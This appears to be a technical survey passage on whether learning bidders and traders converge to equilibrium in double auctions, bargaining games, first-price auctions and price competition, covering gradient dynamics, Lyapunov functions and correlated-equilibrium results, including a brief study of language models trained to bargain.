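With several buyers and sellers, the auction ranks bids from highest to lowest and asks from lowest to highest. It matches them in order as long as each bid is at least as high as its corresponding ask, and the last matched pair sets one price for everyone who trades. No equilibrium formula is known, even for two buyers and one seller. Bichler and colleagues ran NPGA on these markets and measured how far the learned offers were from truthful ones.

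| Market | Buyers' distance from truthful | Sellers' distance from truthful | Buyers' estimated loss | Sellers' estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 buyers, 1 seller | 0.060 | 0.200 | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| 3 buyers, 1 seller | 0.039 | 0.248 | 6.5% | 4.3% |
| 4 buyers, 1 seller | 0.035 | 0.281 | 7.0% | 3.8% |
| 2 buyers, 2 sellers | 0.104 | 0.107 | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 3 buyers, 3 sellers | 0.089 | 0.093 | 3.9% | 3.9% |
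| 4 buyers, 4 sellers | 0.083 | 0.085 | 3.6% | 3.6% |

A lone seller asks for more as buyers are added, because the highest bid is likely to be higher. The buyers have to outbid each other, so they bid close to their values. When the numbers of buyers and sellers grow together, everyone's offers become more truthful. This agrees with a theorem by Cripps and Swinkels (2006) that, as such markets grow, offers in every equilibrium with trade approach truthful ones.

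The evidence of convergence is weaker here than for two traders. A trader could still gain between 3.6 and 7 per cent by deviating, and there is no known equilibrium to compare the results with. When each trader learned its own strategy instead of sharing one with the other buyers or sellers, the results did not differ significantly.

### Bargaining over a fixed sum

The ultimatum game also has multiple equilibria. A firm offers a worker a share of a fixed sum, both get nothing if the worker refuses, and any split can be an equilibrium. In *Last-Iterate Convergence of No-Regret Learning for Equilibria in Bargaining Games*, Kamp, Liebman and Fish (2025) let the firm learn its offer and the worker learn the lowest offer it will accept, both using a form of gradient ascent on probabilities over a grid. The researchers prove that the players' current strategies converge to an approximate equilibrium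 from any starting strategies, without the optimistic steps that zero-sum games require.

To see why, suppose shares come in tenths and the worker's highest demand with any probability is 0.5. The firm keeps 0.5 for certain if it offers 0.5. If it offers 0.4 instead, it keeps 0.6, but only when the worker isn't demanding 0.5. The firm therefore prefers to offer 0.5 as long as the worker demands it with a probability above 1/6. But whenever the firm offers less, the worker loses money by demanding 0.5, so this probability falls. If the firm settles on offering 0.5 before the probability falls below 1/6, the worker no longer loses anything by demanding 0.5, and the process stops. Otherwise, the firm lowers its offers, the worker eventually stops demanding 0.5, and the same thing happens with 0.4 as the highest demand. The highest demand can never rise again, so the process must end.

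The split depends on which side adjusts faster and where both sides start. In simulations, Kamp and colleagues found that the learners converged to many different splits, often unequal ones. When they added a second round in which the worker could make a counter-offer, the learners also developed threats, including some that would have left them worse off if carried out.

### Language models and electricity traders

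Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, trained a small language model by policy gradient to bargain as both buyer and seller, using the same weights for both roles. In each round both sides send a message and a price, and they trade at the midpoint once the bid reaches the ask. The model's reward was its share of the available surplus.

Joint training shifted prices in the seller's favour and led to fewer deals. When one trader knew both sides' limits, total gains fell by up to 14 per cent of the surplus. In one such case, the seller gained 15 per cent of the surplus and the buyer lost 22 per cent. The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem does not explain these losses, because the buyer's value always exceeded the seller's cost. For a bag of rice, for instance, costs ranged from $1.20 to $2.10 and values from $2.10 to $3.00, so both traders could always have accepted a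 price of $2.10. Miceli-Barone and colleagues call the outcome an equilibrium, but their comparison with an even split of the surplus does not show whether either trader could gain by changing only its own strategy.

When the same researchers trained only the seller, prices rose by 35 to 47 per cent of the surplus, and with one training method the average price exceeded the buyer's value. Because the buyer was fixed, it could not learn to refuse. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) and *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) also train a model against a fixed opponent, so they provide no evidence about what happens when both sides adapt.

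Electricity markets are a more practical application. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning-based Joint Design of Low-Carbon P2P Market and Bidding Strategy* (2026), four microgrids with solar panels and batteries trade with each other and learn with a multi-agent version of PPO. The paper compares this method with five other learning algorithms, and its auction rule with three others, but the best-performing method may not have reached an equilibrium. *FairMarket-RL* (2025) trains sellers who post prices and quantities, and buyers who then divide their demand among the sellers. It adds guidance from a language model to make trading fairer, which changes the traders' objectives and therefore the equilibria.

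*ABIDES-MARL* (2025), which trains traders in a simulated financial market with PPO, does not count a point where training settles as an equilibrium. *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework* (2026) adds a separate test for equilibrium. It trains electricity generators to submit offers in a simulated 39-node network. Prices and profits fell quickly over the first 200 or so training episodes, but the paper treats the result as an approximate equilibrium only if the generators' estimated gain from deviating is small enough.

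## Conditions under which bidders' strategies converge

The convergence proof for bilateral trade covers only traders who start close to the linear equilibrium. A stronger guarantee would be that the strategies players use converge from any sensible start. Most theorems that guarantee this require the game to satisfy one of two inequalities, and first-price auctions satisfy neither. A 2026 proof for these auctions needs neither inequality, but it assumes that all bidders share one strategy.

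### Monotone games and the Minty condition

Let x be the list of all players' parameters and g(x) the list of their direct gradients. A game is monotone if

(x − y) · (g(x) − g(y)) ≤ 0 for all x and y,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. For a single learner, this is the familiar condition that the payoff is concave, so its slope never rises as the strategy increases. Rosen studied a strict version for games in 1965, in which the product is negative whenever x and y differ. A strictly monotone game can't have two sets of strategies at which all gradients are zero, because the product for that pair would be zero.

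Let x* be an equilibrium at which all gradients are zero, and let the players follow their gradients in continuous time. The squared distance from their strategies x to x* changes at the rate 2(x − x*) · g(x). Setting y = x* in the inequality shows that this rate is never positive. In a strictly monotone game, it is negative everywhere except at x*, so the strategies keep getting closer to the equilibrium.

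This argument uses the inequality only for pairs that include the equilibrium. The Minty condition requires just that much:

(x − x*) · g(x) ≤ 0 for every x.

Under the Minty condition, the players' joint gradient never points away from the equilibrium. Every monotone game satisfies this condition at its equilibrium, and so do some non-monotone games.

Ordinary gradient steps can still spiral outwards under this condition, as they do in the xy game, so the condition is most useful for extragradient and related methods.

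For bid functions, the sum over entries becomes an average over values. In a second-price auction where two bidders have uniformly distributed values and share an increasing strategy α(v), the gradient at value v is (v − α(v))/α′(v). This always points from the current bid towards the true value, so the Minty condition holds. In *The Convergence of Learning Algorithms in Bayesian Auction Games*, Bichler, Lunowa and colleagues prove that the condition holds for any number of symmetric bidders, but that the auction is not monotone even with two.

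### How the first-price auction violates both

In the first-price auction the gradient is −v + (v − α(v))/α′(v). Bichler, Lunowa and colleagues show that the auction is not monotone by comparing two strategies. In the first, the bidder bids 61 per cent of the value. In the second, the bidder bids the full value for values up to 1/3, after which the bid rises with a slope of 0.1 until the value reaches 2/3, and then with a slope of 0.63. The difference in bids times the difference in gradients averages about +0.001, but monotonicity requires an average of zero or less.

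Bichler, Hierhager and Höhener work out a counterexample to the Minty condition in full. In it, both bidders bid 0.8v at values v up to 1/2 and 0.3 + 0.2v at higher values. They bid more than the equilibrium bid v/2 at every value strictly between 0 and 1.

| Value | Bid | Equilibrium bid | Error | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.125 | +0.075 | −0.19 |
| 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.20 | +0.12 | −0.30 |
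| 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.30 | +0.12 | +0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.375 | +0.075 | +0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.45 | +0.03 | +1.20 |

Learning corrects the error at values below 1/2, but at higher values, where bidders already bid too much, it makes them bid even more. This happens because all bids from the upper half of values lie between 0.4 and 0.5. A bidder with a value of 0.75 that raises its bid by 0.01 beats an extra 5 per cent of rivals and earns a surplus of 0.30 on each extra win, for a gain of 0.015. The raise costs it only 0.0075, because it pays the extra 0.01 in the 75 per cent of sales it was already winning.

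The error times the gradient contributes −3/320 from the lower half of values and +6/320 from the upper half, for a total of +3/320. The mean-square error, which starts at 0.0075, therefore rises at first, at a rate of about 0.019 per unit of learning time. (A unit of learning time is 1/h steps of size h.)

The Minty condition can fail even when bidders start close to the equilibrium. Bichler, Lunowa and colleagues take a strategy that equals v/2 except near the top of the value range, where it rises with a slope of 0.8 and then 0.2. As they narrow the range of values containing this bend, the bids come arbitrarily close to equilibrium, but the condition still fails. The failure depends on the bend, since two bidders who use linear shading satisfy both inequalities near the equilibrium, even if they learn separately.

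Simulations still converge. The same researchers ran gradient ascent on shared strategies made of up to sixteen straight pieces, from 100 random starts for each number of pieces. The distance to equilibrium fell consistently, though slowly when there were many pieces. Both inequalities are sufficient for convergence but not necessary, so the simulations don't contradict them, though the convergence needs a different explanation.

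### A distance that does fall

The Minty condition makes the squared Euclidean distance to the equilibrium a Lyapunov function. Even when that distance sometimes rises, another function may still fall along every learning path.

Bichler, Lunowa and colleagues found one for shared strategies with two straight pieces. Let b₁ be the slope at values below 1/2 and b₂ the slope above, both equal to 1/2 in equilibrium. Their function is

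L = 10(b₁ − 1/2)² + 26(b₂ − 1/2)².

The strategy in the table has slopes of 0.8 and 0.2, with gradients of 0.156 and 0.125 respectively. Both slopes are increasing, so the 0.8 slope moves away from 1/2 while the 0.2 slope moves towards it. With equal weights, the squared distance from 1/2 rises because the 0.8 slope is changing faster. With weights of 10 on the 0.8 slope and 26 on the 0.2 slope, the weighted squared distance L falls from 3.24 at a rate of about 1.01.

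To prove that L falls everywhere, the researchers write its rate of change as a sum of products. Each product multiplies a quantity that the limits on the slopes keep non-negative by a quadratic expression that is negative except at the equilibrium. Two-piece strategies therefore converge from every permitted start. For three and four pieces, the algebra is too long to do by hand, so the researchers instead used a computer search, which returned candidate functions.

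### The learning equation

A strategy with a few straight pieces is still a restriction. To remove it, let the bid at every value move along its own gradient. In continuous time, the shared strategy then follows

∂α/∂t = −v + (v − α)/α′.

Let y = α − v/2 be the error at each value, so that α′ = 1/2 + y′. Substituting and collecting terms gives

∂y/∂t = −(v/α′) y′ − y/α′.

The term with y′ is a transport term, which moves the pattern of errors towards higher values at speed v/α′. If bidders with middling values bid too much, bidders with slightly higher values face more rival bids just below their own and raise their bids, as in the table. The last term is a damping term, which shrinks the error at the rate 1/α′.

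In the simplest case both bidders bid kv. The whole equation then reduces to

dk/dt = (1 − 2k)/k,

which is positive when k is below 1/2 and negative when k is above it. From any start between 0 and 1, k moves steadily to 1/2 without overshooting. A pair that starts at a quarter of its value reaches 0.45 after 0.30 units of learning time and 0.49 after 0.68. Near the equilibrium the error shrinks like e^(−4t).

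For curved strategies, where the error has a smooth peak, y′ is zero and α′ is 1/2, so transport has no effect and the peak falls at the rate 2y. Errors elsewhere may grow as transport brings in larger ones from lower values, but they can't exceed the peak. In the example from the table, after 0.05 units of learning time the error at a value of 0.75 has risen from 0.075 to about 0.095, while the largest error has fallen from 0.150 to about 0.136. The mean-square error can rise because a large error spreads over more values as its peak shrinks.

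Proving this is harder because the strategies do not stay smooth. Bichler, Hierhager and Höhener give a smooth starting strategy that develops a corner within 1/200 of a unit of learning time, and the slope in the equation does not exist at the corner. They therefore compare whole curves instead of following one peak. If the largest error is e, the strategy lies between the curves v/2 + e and v/2 − e. If all bidders used the upper curve, they would lower every bid at the rate 2e, and if all used the lower curve, they would raise every bid at that rate. Two shared strategies that start in order stay in order, because where their curves touch smoothly they have the same bid and slope, and therefore the same gradient. The two outer curves converge to the equilibrium, and the actual strategy stays between them, so it converges too.

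### The theorem for Möbius pricing games

Bichler, Hierhager and Höhener published the general result in November 2026. It covers a class that they call Möbius pricing games, which have two properties. The direct cost or benefit of changing a bid must not depend on the bid itself, and the surplus at stake in a tie must change linearly with the bid. In a first-price auction, raising the bid by a cent costs a winner exactly one cent, and the surplus in a tie is v minus the bid. (The name comes from the way the gradient depends on the slope, as a ratio that mathematicians call a Möbius transformation.)

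The class includes:

- first-price auctions, with or without a fixed reserve price;
- sales of several identical units in which each bidder wants one and pays its bid;
- auctions of ranked advertising slots in which winners pay their bids;
- price competition in which the cheapest firm serves a fixed demand.

Platform fees and an uncertain number of rivals do not change the structure, but three other changes take a game outside the class. If bidders are risk-averse, the utility from winning is no longer linear in the bid. If customers buy less at higher prices, the cost of changing a price depends on the price. In all-pay contests, the whole prize is at stake in a tie whatever the bid, so the damping term disappears.

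For first-price auctions, the starting strategy can be any continuous function that never decreases with the value and never bids below zero or above the value. It may have flat parts, where bidders with different values make the same bid. The values need a continuous density that is at least some f₋ > 0 everywhere. From every such start, the largest error falls continually until it reaches zero, with the guarantees

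error ≤ e^(−f₋t) for two bidders,

error ≤ (1 + (n − 2) f₋ⁿ⁻¹ t)^(−1/(n−2)) for n ≥ 3 bidders.

For uniform values f₋ is 1, and the bounds imply the following learning times.

| Bidders | Time to guarantee an error of 0.1 | Time to guarantee an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 9 | 99 |
| 4 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 5 | 333 | 333,000 |
| 10 | 12.5 million | 1.25 × 10¹⁵ |

These are upper limits, and for two uniform bidders the argument with the two curves gives a faster rate, e^(−2t). But with three or more bidders, the error actually shrinks only as a power of time from some starting points, because the gradient is weak at low values. With uniform values, a bidder could gain at most 2(1 + n) times the largest error by deviating, and usually much less.

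The limit is an equilibrium in every game of the class where the payoff is a profit margin times a chance of winning, which includes first-price auctions. In other games it need not be. The paper describes a family of pricing games with an extra profit term of size θ that has no effect on the gradients. Whatever the value of θ, a firm with cost c learns to charge (1 + c)/2. These prices form an equilibrium only if θ is at most 27/16. Above that, a firm with zero cost would earn more by charging 2/3 than 1/2, but it stays at 1/2 because its gradient there is zero.

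A version of the learning rule that can run on a computer divides the values into a grid and estimates slopes from neighbouring bids. It needs a minimum slope because, where bids bunch together, a small error in the estimated gradient can distort the steepness of the strategy. With exact gradients and two bidders whose values are uniformly distributed, the error is guaranteed to fall below 0.01 within about 9,100 rounds. With three bidders, reaching even an error of 0.1 may take up to 1.5 million rounds. If the gradient estimates are noisy but right on average, and the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the bids converge with probability 1 to the rest point on the grid.

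If bids start flat, for example with everyone bidding zero, the equation treats the flatness as an infinitely strong push upwards, and the bids leave zero at once. The gradient does not exist at this point, and this way of extending it is a choice, though a reasonable one, since the smallest positive bid would win every sale. The proof shows that the grid method extends the gradient the same way, but not that every learner does. A learner that uses only the slopes of its realised payoffs would stay at zero.

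### Price competition and the search for Lyapunov functions

Excluding price-sensitive demand leaves out many ordinary markets. *Stability Beyond Minty* (Höhener and Bichler, 2026) studies markets with such demand. Two to four firms have private costs between 0 and 1, and the firm with the lowest price p serves the whole market, selling (1 − p)ˢ units. If s is 0, demand is fixed and the game is equivalent to a first-price auction after a change of variables. With two firms and uniformly distributed costs, a firm with cost c then charges (1 + c)/2 in equilibrium. If s is 1, it charges (1 + 2c)/3, so a firm with zero cost charges 1/3 instead of 1/2.

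They prove that the Minty condition fails arbitrarily close to equilibrium for every s. The counterexample is again a bend, where the price rises slightly too slowly with cost over a short interval and slightly too fast over the next. The condition fails for any such bend, however slight, if the intervals are short enough. It also fails for prices made of straight segments, if there are enough segments and they can be nearly flat. The problem may therefore not appear in a model with very few segments.

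No general theorem covers these games, so Höhener and Bichler had a computer look for a Lyapunov function in each one:

1. Write the function as a polynomial in the slopes of the segments, with unknown coefficients, so that it is zero at the equilibrium.
2. Require it to be positive everywhere else and to fall along the learning path from every permitted set of slopes. When a slope reaches its limit, the correction that keeps it within the limit must not raise the function.
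3. Replace each requirement with an algebraic identity that implies it. The identity expresses the relevant quantity as a sum of squares, plus other sums of squares multiplied by quantities that the limits on the slopes keep non-negative. Such an expression cannot be negative anywhere in the permitted range, so there is no need to check points one by one.
4. Have a numerical solver look for coefficients, and try polynomials of higher degree if it finds none.

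The study combined 27 markets, which differed in the number of firms, the distribution of costs and the shape of demand, with strategies of two, three or four segments, producing 81 games. It examined each game under three learning rules, for a total of 243 systems. The Euclidean rule is ordinary gradient ascent, the entropic rule multiplies each slope's gradient by the slope, and the Burg rule multiplies it by the square of the slope. Exact arithmetic confirmed that the Minty condition fails in 37 games, and so in 111 systems. The test was inconclusive for the other 44 games.

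The solver returned a candidate function for all 243 systems.

| Learning rule | Degree 2 | Degree 4 | Degree 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 81 | 0 | 0 |
| Entropic | 77 | 4 | 0 |
| Burg | 47 | 26 | 8 |

The systems with a confirmed Minty failure did not need more complicated functions than the others. The average degree was 2.38 in both groups, which suggests that the Minty condition is a poor guide to how hard it is to establish convergence in these markets.

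The solver works with rounded numbers, so its output is only a candidate proof until someone rebuilds each identity from it and checks that the identity holds within a stated tolerance. Six outputs need separate treatment because the program rounded the required rate of decrease to zero. They come from two games, each run under all three learning rules. Both games have four firms, four segments, costs concentrated at low values and price-sensitive demand. For these six, a valid output would show only that the function never rises, so learning could still stall away from the equilibrium. According to the eigenvalue test, the equilibria do attract nearby play, but so weakly that the slowest part of the error would take between 1.7 and 4.6 million units of learning time to halve. Another 15 systems have a required rate above zero but below 0.00001, which leaves little room for rounding errors.

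The remaining outputs are strong evidence, though weaker than the exact proof for two-piece bidding strategies, and they apply only to the numbers of segments tested. The calculation grows quickly with each added segment, and the largest one had 181,800 variables.

### One strategy for every bidder

Both 2026 papers assume symmetric self-play, in which all players use the same strategy and make the same update. This is a natural way to compute an equilibrium, and it misses none in symmetric first-price auctions, where the only equilibrium is the symmetric one. But it poorly describes rival companies that each run their own bidding software.

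Suppose two bidders use separate strategies α₁ and α₂. When the first has value v, its gradient is

−w + (v − α₁(v))/α₂′(w),

where w is the value at which the rival makes the same bid. The first bidder's learning now depends on the slope of the rival's strategy at a different value, and the argument that curves stay in order breaks down. With linear shading, a bidder that bids 40 per cent of its value has a gradient of 0.111 against a rival at 60 per cent and 0.083 against a rival at 80 per cent. Compare two markets that differ only in this way. The second starts with bids at least as high as the first's, but the first bidder raises its bids faster in the first market, so the order does not last.

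If bidders start from the same strategy but estimate their gradients from different samples, their strategies differ after one update. The theorem allows noise in the gradient estimates only if every bidder uses the same estimate at each value. Learning speeds may vary with the value and the bid, but not between bidders. The theorem does not cover neural networks, even in the symmetric version of NPGA, because changing one weight changes the bids at many values at once.

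Two bidders who learn linear shading separately also converge when they start near equilibrium, as the eigenvalues in the earlier section showed, and most experiments with separate learners have converged. There is still no proof of convergence for general strategies and distant starts, and Bichler, Hierhager and Höhener name this as the main open question. The theorem of Ahunbay and colleagues does not require a shared strategy, but it concerns average play among bidders who know each other's values.

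The two results also don't cover a seller who changes the rules. In a first-price auction with two uniform bidders and a reserve of r, the equilibrium bid is v/2 + r²/(2v) at values above r. Raising the reserve from 0 to 1/2 raises the equilibrium bid for a bidder with a value of 1 from 0.5 to 0.625. If the seller then keeps the reserve fixed, the theorem applies again from any admissible start. A reserve speeds up the guaranteed convergence because it excludes the low-value bidders who almost never win. With ten uniform bidders and a reserve of 1/2, the theorem implies that the largest error shrinks by a factor of ten about every 26 units of learning time.

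If the bidders shared a strategy, a seller that waited that long between changes would therefore set each new reserve after the bids had nearly settled. Whether the reserve would also settle depends on how the seller responds to the bids and whether the bidders anticipate that response. Neither paper models a seller that learns.

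## What average play converges to

The last-iterate theorem for first-price auctions does not cover rivals who each run their own learning program, but more is known about how such bidders bid on average over many auctions. These results start from a guarantee that holds for each gradient learner whatever its rivals do.

### Why gradient ascent keeps regret small

External regret, the regret used in the earlier sections, is the extra payoff a bidder would have earned by repeating the best single bid in every round, with its rivals' bids unchanged.

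Suppose the bidder chooses from a finite list of bids. Let xₜ be the probabilities it assigns to those bids in round t, and let gₜ list what each bid would have earned on average in that round. The expected payoff is gₜ · xₜ, so gₜ is also the direct gradient. Online gradient ascent adds ηgₜ to the probabilities and then moves to the nearest valid set of probabilities.

Let x* be the best single bid in hindsight. If x* would have earned m more than xₜ in some round, the step reduces the squared distance to x* by at least 2ηm − η²G², where G is the greatest possible length of gₜ. A bidder that misses out on a lot therefore moves closer to x*. The squared distance starts at 2 or less and can't fall below zero, so over T rounds the missed payoffs add up to at most

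1/η + ηG²T/2.

With the best fixed step size, this bound is G√(2T), which grows more slowly than T. With ten possible bids and payoffs between 0 and 1, regret is at most 0.045 per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.0045 after a million.

### Coarse correlated equilibrium

Average play is the distribution of bids pooled over all T rounds, with bids from the same round kept together. If every bidder's regret per round shrinks to zero, no bidder could have gained by committing in advance to one fixed bid. This is the definition of a coarse correlated equilibrium, so average play approaches the set of these equilibria. Hartline stresses that bids can cycle forever and still satisfy this condition.

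The set can be very large. Feldman, Lucier and Nisan (2016), in *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions*, study first-price auctions in which the bidders know each other's values. Suppose two bidders both value the item at 1. Competition should push both bids up to 1, leaving the bidders with nothing. But suppose instead that they always make the same bid as each other, and that this common bid varies from round to round. It is at most x with probability

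F(x) = 1/(e(1 − x)) for x from 0 to 1 − 1/e.

Both bidders bid the same amount in each round, which is zero in 37 per cent of rounds and never more than 0.63. The average bid is 1 − 2/e, or about 0.26, and each bidder wins half the time, so each earns 1/e, or about 0.37. A bidder that switched to a fixed bid just above y would win whenever the common bid was at most y and would earn (1 − y)F(y), which is also 1/e for every y up to 0.63. Neither bidder therefore has any regret, but the seller gets about a quarter of what competition would bring.

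Feldman and colleagues prove that revenue can't fall below this share of the second-highest value in any coarse correlated equilibrium. The minimum rises quickly with the number of bidders. For n bidders who all value the item at 1, the same calculation gives 1 − n/eⁿ⁻¹, which is 0.59 for three bidders and 0.80 for four. Zhang (2026), in *Coarse Revenue Guarantee in First Price Auction and Beyond*, finds that identical bids are again the worst case for the seller when bidders share a common value, whatever information they have about it. The guaranteed revenue in that setting is also positive and increases with the number of bidders.

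The low-revenue outcome is possible only because a coarse equilibrium rules out so few profitable deviations. A bidder that knows it and its rival are both about to bid 0.3 could bid 0.31 and win every time instead of half the time. A correlated equilibrium rules out gains of this kind, and Feldman and colleagues show that in every correlated equilibrium of this auction the highest-value bidder wins and pays at least the second-highest value. Learners with vanishing swap regret reach correlated equilibria, but gradient ascent does not guarantee vanishing swap regret, so the question is whether gradient learners' bids could rise and fall together as in the example.

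### Mean-based bidders in competition

Researchers first ruled out such outcomes for mean-based bidders, which rarely choose a bid whose past record is clearly worse than another's. In *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (Feng, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2020), each bidder receives a new private value every round and keeps a separate record for each value. All bidders first bid at random for a fixed number of rounds. After that, with high probability, they bid truthfully in second-price auctions. In first-price auctions with two bidders and uniform values, they bid within one grid step of half their value.

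The first-price result depends heavily on the random phase. Against a rival whose bids are uniform on [0, 1], a bid of b earns b(v − b) on average, which is highest at b = v/2. This is also the equilibrium bid, so both bidders start with a record that favours it, and the proof shows that the advantage lasts. With another value distribution, random bidding would still favour v/2, but the equilibrium bid would generally be different.

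The random phase must also be very long. With ten bid levels, the first-price result guarantees nothing until the bidders have bid at random in more than a billion auctions. Feng and colleagues saw much faster convergence in their experiments, including some with deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the payoff of each bid.

*Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2023) does not use a random phase but assumes that each bidder's value stays fixed. Values and bids are whole numbers, and bidders always bid below their values. The outcome depends on how many bidders share the highest value.

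To see why, suppose that two bidders each value the item at 10. If the rival bids 0, a bid of 0 wins half the time and earns 5 on average, while a bid of 1 earns 9. If the rival bids 1, a bid of 0 earns nothing and a bid of 1 earns 4.5 on average. Against higher bids, both lose. Bidding 0 therefore earns less in total than bidding 1, and both bidders abandon it. Once nobody bids 0, the same comparison eliminates 1, then 2, and so on up to 7. The process can stop at 8 because, against a rival that bids 8, a bid of 8 wins half the time and earns 1 on average, the same as a bid of 9. With three such bidders, a bid of 8 would win only a third of the time when the others also bid 8, so bidders abandon it too.

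Deng and colleagues accordingly prove the following:

- If at least three bidders share the highest value v, their current strategies converge to bidding v − 1 with certainty.
- If two share it, then in almost all rounds either both bid v − 1 or both bid v − 2. Which of these happens can vary between algorithms and even between runs of the same algorithm. At v − 2 the current strategies may keep jumping away.
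- If one bidder has the highest value, play may not approach a Nash equilibrium in either sense.

The paper's example of the last case has values of 10, 7 and 7. The strongest bidder always bids 7, while its two rivals bid 6 and 1, then 1 and 6, then 1 and 1, and repeat. In every third round the strongest bidder could have won with a bid of 2, so those rounds are not equilibria. The losing bids never settle, but they don't affect revenue or welfare, because the same bidder wins at a price of 7 every time, just as it would in a second-price auction with truthful bids.

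### What gradient ascent adds

These proofs do not carry over to gradient ascent, which is not mean-based. Ahunbay and colleagues note that gradient ascent is not even guaranteed to stop playing an action that always earns less than some other action. However, it does have a guarantee that goes beyond external regret.

Let h be a smooth function of the bidder's probabilities x. A gradient step of size η changes h by about η∇h(x) · g, where g is the payoff gradient. The product ∇h(x) · g is also the rate at which the bidder's payoff would rise if it shifted its probabilities in the direction ∇h(x). Since h is bounded, it can't keep rising, so the average gain the bidder misses in that direction over T rounds is at most the range of h divided by ηT, plus an error proportional to η. Both terms vanish if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate.

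The function h is called a potential. Its gradient must only move probability between bids, and must not take any from a bid whose probability is already zero. External regret is the special case where h is minus half the squared distance to x*, so that its gradient is x* − x, the shift towards always making the bid x*.

Only some changes of strategy are gradients of a potential. One is "whenever I would bid 3, pick one of the other bids at random", and the same rule for any group of bids is also a gradient. Another arranges some bids in a circle and replaces each one with one of its two neighbours, chosen at random. But with more than two possible bids, "whenever I would bid 3, bid 4 instead" is not a gradient, because it moves probability with a rotation that no gradient can have. This is why gradient ascent may have swap regret.

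Ahunbay and Bichler showed in 2025 that combinations of these random replacements are the only linear changes against which gradient ascent always has vanishing regret. They called a distribution of play a semicoarse correlated equilibrium if no player can gain on average from any of these changes. Every correlated equilibrium is semicoarse, and every semicoarse equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

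Semicoarse equilibrium excludes the low-revenue outcome, and so explains convergence, when three bidders share the highest value, but it narrowly fails to when only two do. Suppose two bidders with values of 10 always make the same bid. In rounds where both bid 0, each earns 5 on average. If one of them instead picked a bid from 1 to 9 at random, it would always win and would also earn 5 on average. The replacement gains nothing, so the identical bids pass the test. With three bidders, each earns only 3.33 on average when all bid 0, so the same replacement is profitable and the outcome fails the test.

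### First-price auctions with known values

Ahunbay and colleagues closed this gap in June 2026 by using cubic potentials instead of quadratic ones. These allow a replacement that puts more weight on the next bid up, where winning is cheapest. For example, a bidder who always bids 0 would move 39 per cent of the shifted probability to a bid of 1 and about 8 per cent to each bid from 2 to 9. Against a rival who bids 0, these bids earn an average of 6.25 instead of 5. If the bidder bids 0 only occasionally, the potential allows less extra weight on the next bid up.

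Their theorem uses the same whole-number auction as Deng and colleagues. The two bidders with the highest values, v₁ and v₂, both use online gradient ascent, possibly with different step sizes. All other bidders may do anything except bid their value or more. Over time,

average revenue is at least v₂ − 2, and average welfare is at least v₁ − 2.

If v₁ exceeds v₂ by more than 2, average revenue converges to v₂ and average welfare to v₁. With values of 10, 7 and 7, the strongest bidder therefore bids 7 in almost every round.

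The proof eliminates the strongest bidder's low bids one at a time:

1. Suppose that this bidder has already stopped bidding below some number ℓ, and consider the rounds in which it bids ℓ.
2. If a rival bids more than ℓ, the strongest bidder loses the auction and would gain by moving to a random higher bid.
3. If all rivals bid ℓ or less, the second bidder would gain by moving to higher bids in the tilted proportions.
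4. A weighted sum of the two bidders' potentials therefore rises whenever the strongest bidder bids ℓ. Its range is limited, so the share of such rounds must shrink to zero.
5. Remove ℓ from the list and repeat the argument for ℓ + 1, stopping at v₂ − 2.

Real learners never remove a bid completely, and a few leftover low bids could disrupt the later stages. To handle this, Ahunbay and colleagues combine the potentials from all stages into one, weighted so that gains from the early stages outweigh errors in the later ones.

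These weights make the bound on the learning time grow exponentially with v₂. If bids are in cents and the second-highest value is 10 dollars, v₂ is 1,000, so the possible revenue loss of two cents is negligible, but the guaranteed learning time is far too long to be useful. Ahunbay and colleagues suspect that a better choice of weights could give a polynomial bound. The two-cent loss can't be ruled out in general, because if two bidders share the highest value v and everyone else's value is lower by more than 2, both bidding v − 2 is an equilibrium.

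The theorem rules out the collapse to 26 per cent of the value for gradient learners, at least in the long run. But the current bids may keep moving between v₂ − 2, v₂ − 1 and v₂.

### Private values: what is proved and what is computed

When values are private and change from round to round, a coarse correlated equilibrium can also be more competitive than the usual equilibrium. In an example from Feng and colleagues, two bidders with uniformly distributed values both bid the average of their values, and the one with the higher value adds a tiny amount. This raises average revenue from 1/3 to 1/2. But each bid depends on the rival's value, which separate learners cannot observe.

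Bürgermeister and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that a bidder's bid reveal nothing about its rival's value. They then apply the semicoarse test separately at each value. They prove that if all bidders use projected gradient ascent with suitably shrinking steps on a grid, every limit of their average play is a semicoarse equilibrium in this sense. The result holds for any finite game with private information, but it requires exact gradients rather than estimates from sampled auctions.

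The proof does not determine how large the set of semicoarse equilibria is. Bürgermeister and colleagues use computation to answer this question for first-price auctions with two bidders. Because the conditions that define a semicoarse equilibrium are all linear, a linear program can find the one whose bids are furthest from the Bayes-Nash equilibrium. If that one is close to the Bayes-Nash equilibrium, average play must be close to it too.

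One example in the paper uses values with density 2v on [0, 1], for which the equilibrium bid is 2v/3. If the grid divides the range into ξ steps, the largest mean-square distance from equilibrium is roughly 1/(10ξ). The typical error in a bid is therefore at most about 0.07 with 20 steps and about 0.06 with 30. Finer grids are hard to compute, since the program for 30 steps already has about 180,000 variables. If the trend continued, guaranteeing a typical error of at most 0.01 would take about 1,000 steps.

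The value distribution determines how much the semicoarse test adds. If F is strictly concave, so low values are more common than high ones, earlier theory shows that the set of coarse equilibria shrinks to the Bayes-Nash equilibrium as the grid gets finer. Any no-regret learners then bid close to equilibrium on average. In the example with density 2v, high values are more common and the coarse set stays large, but the semicoarse set shrinks.

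The semicoarse set shrinks more slowly when values are heavily concentrated, either at the top of the range or around one point. In the extreme case, where both bidders always have the same known value, the set stays large, as the identical bids above suggest. Ahunbay and colleagues needed cubic potentials for that case. They call private values a natural next application of their method, but nobody has yet used it to prove that the set shrinks.

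### Evidence from advertising auctions

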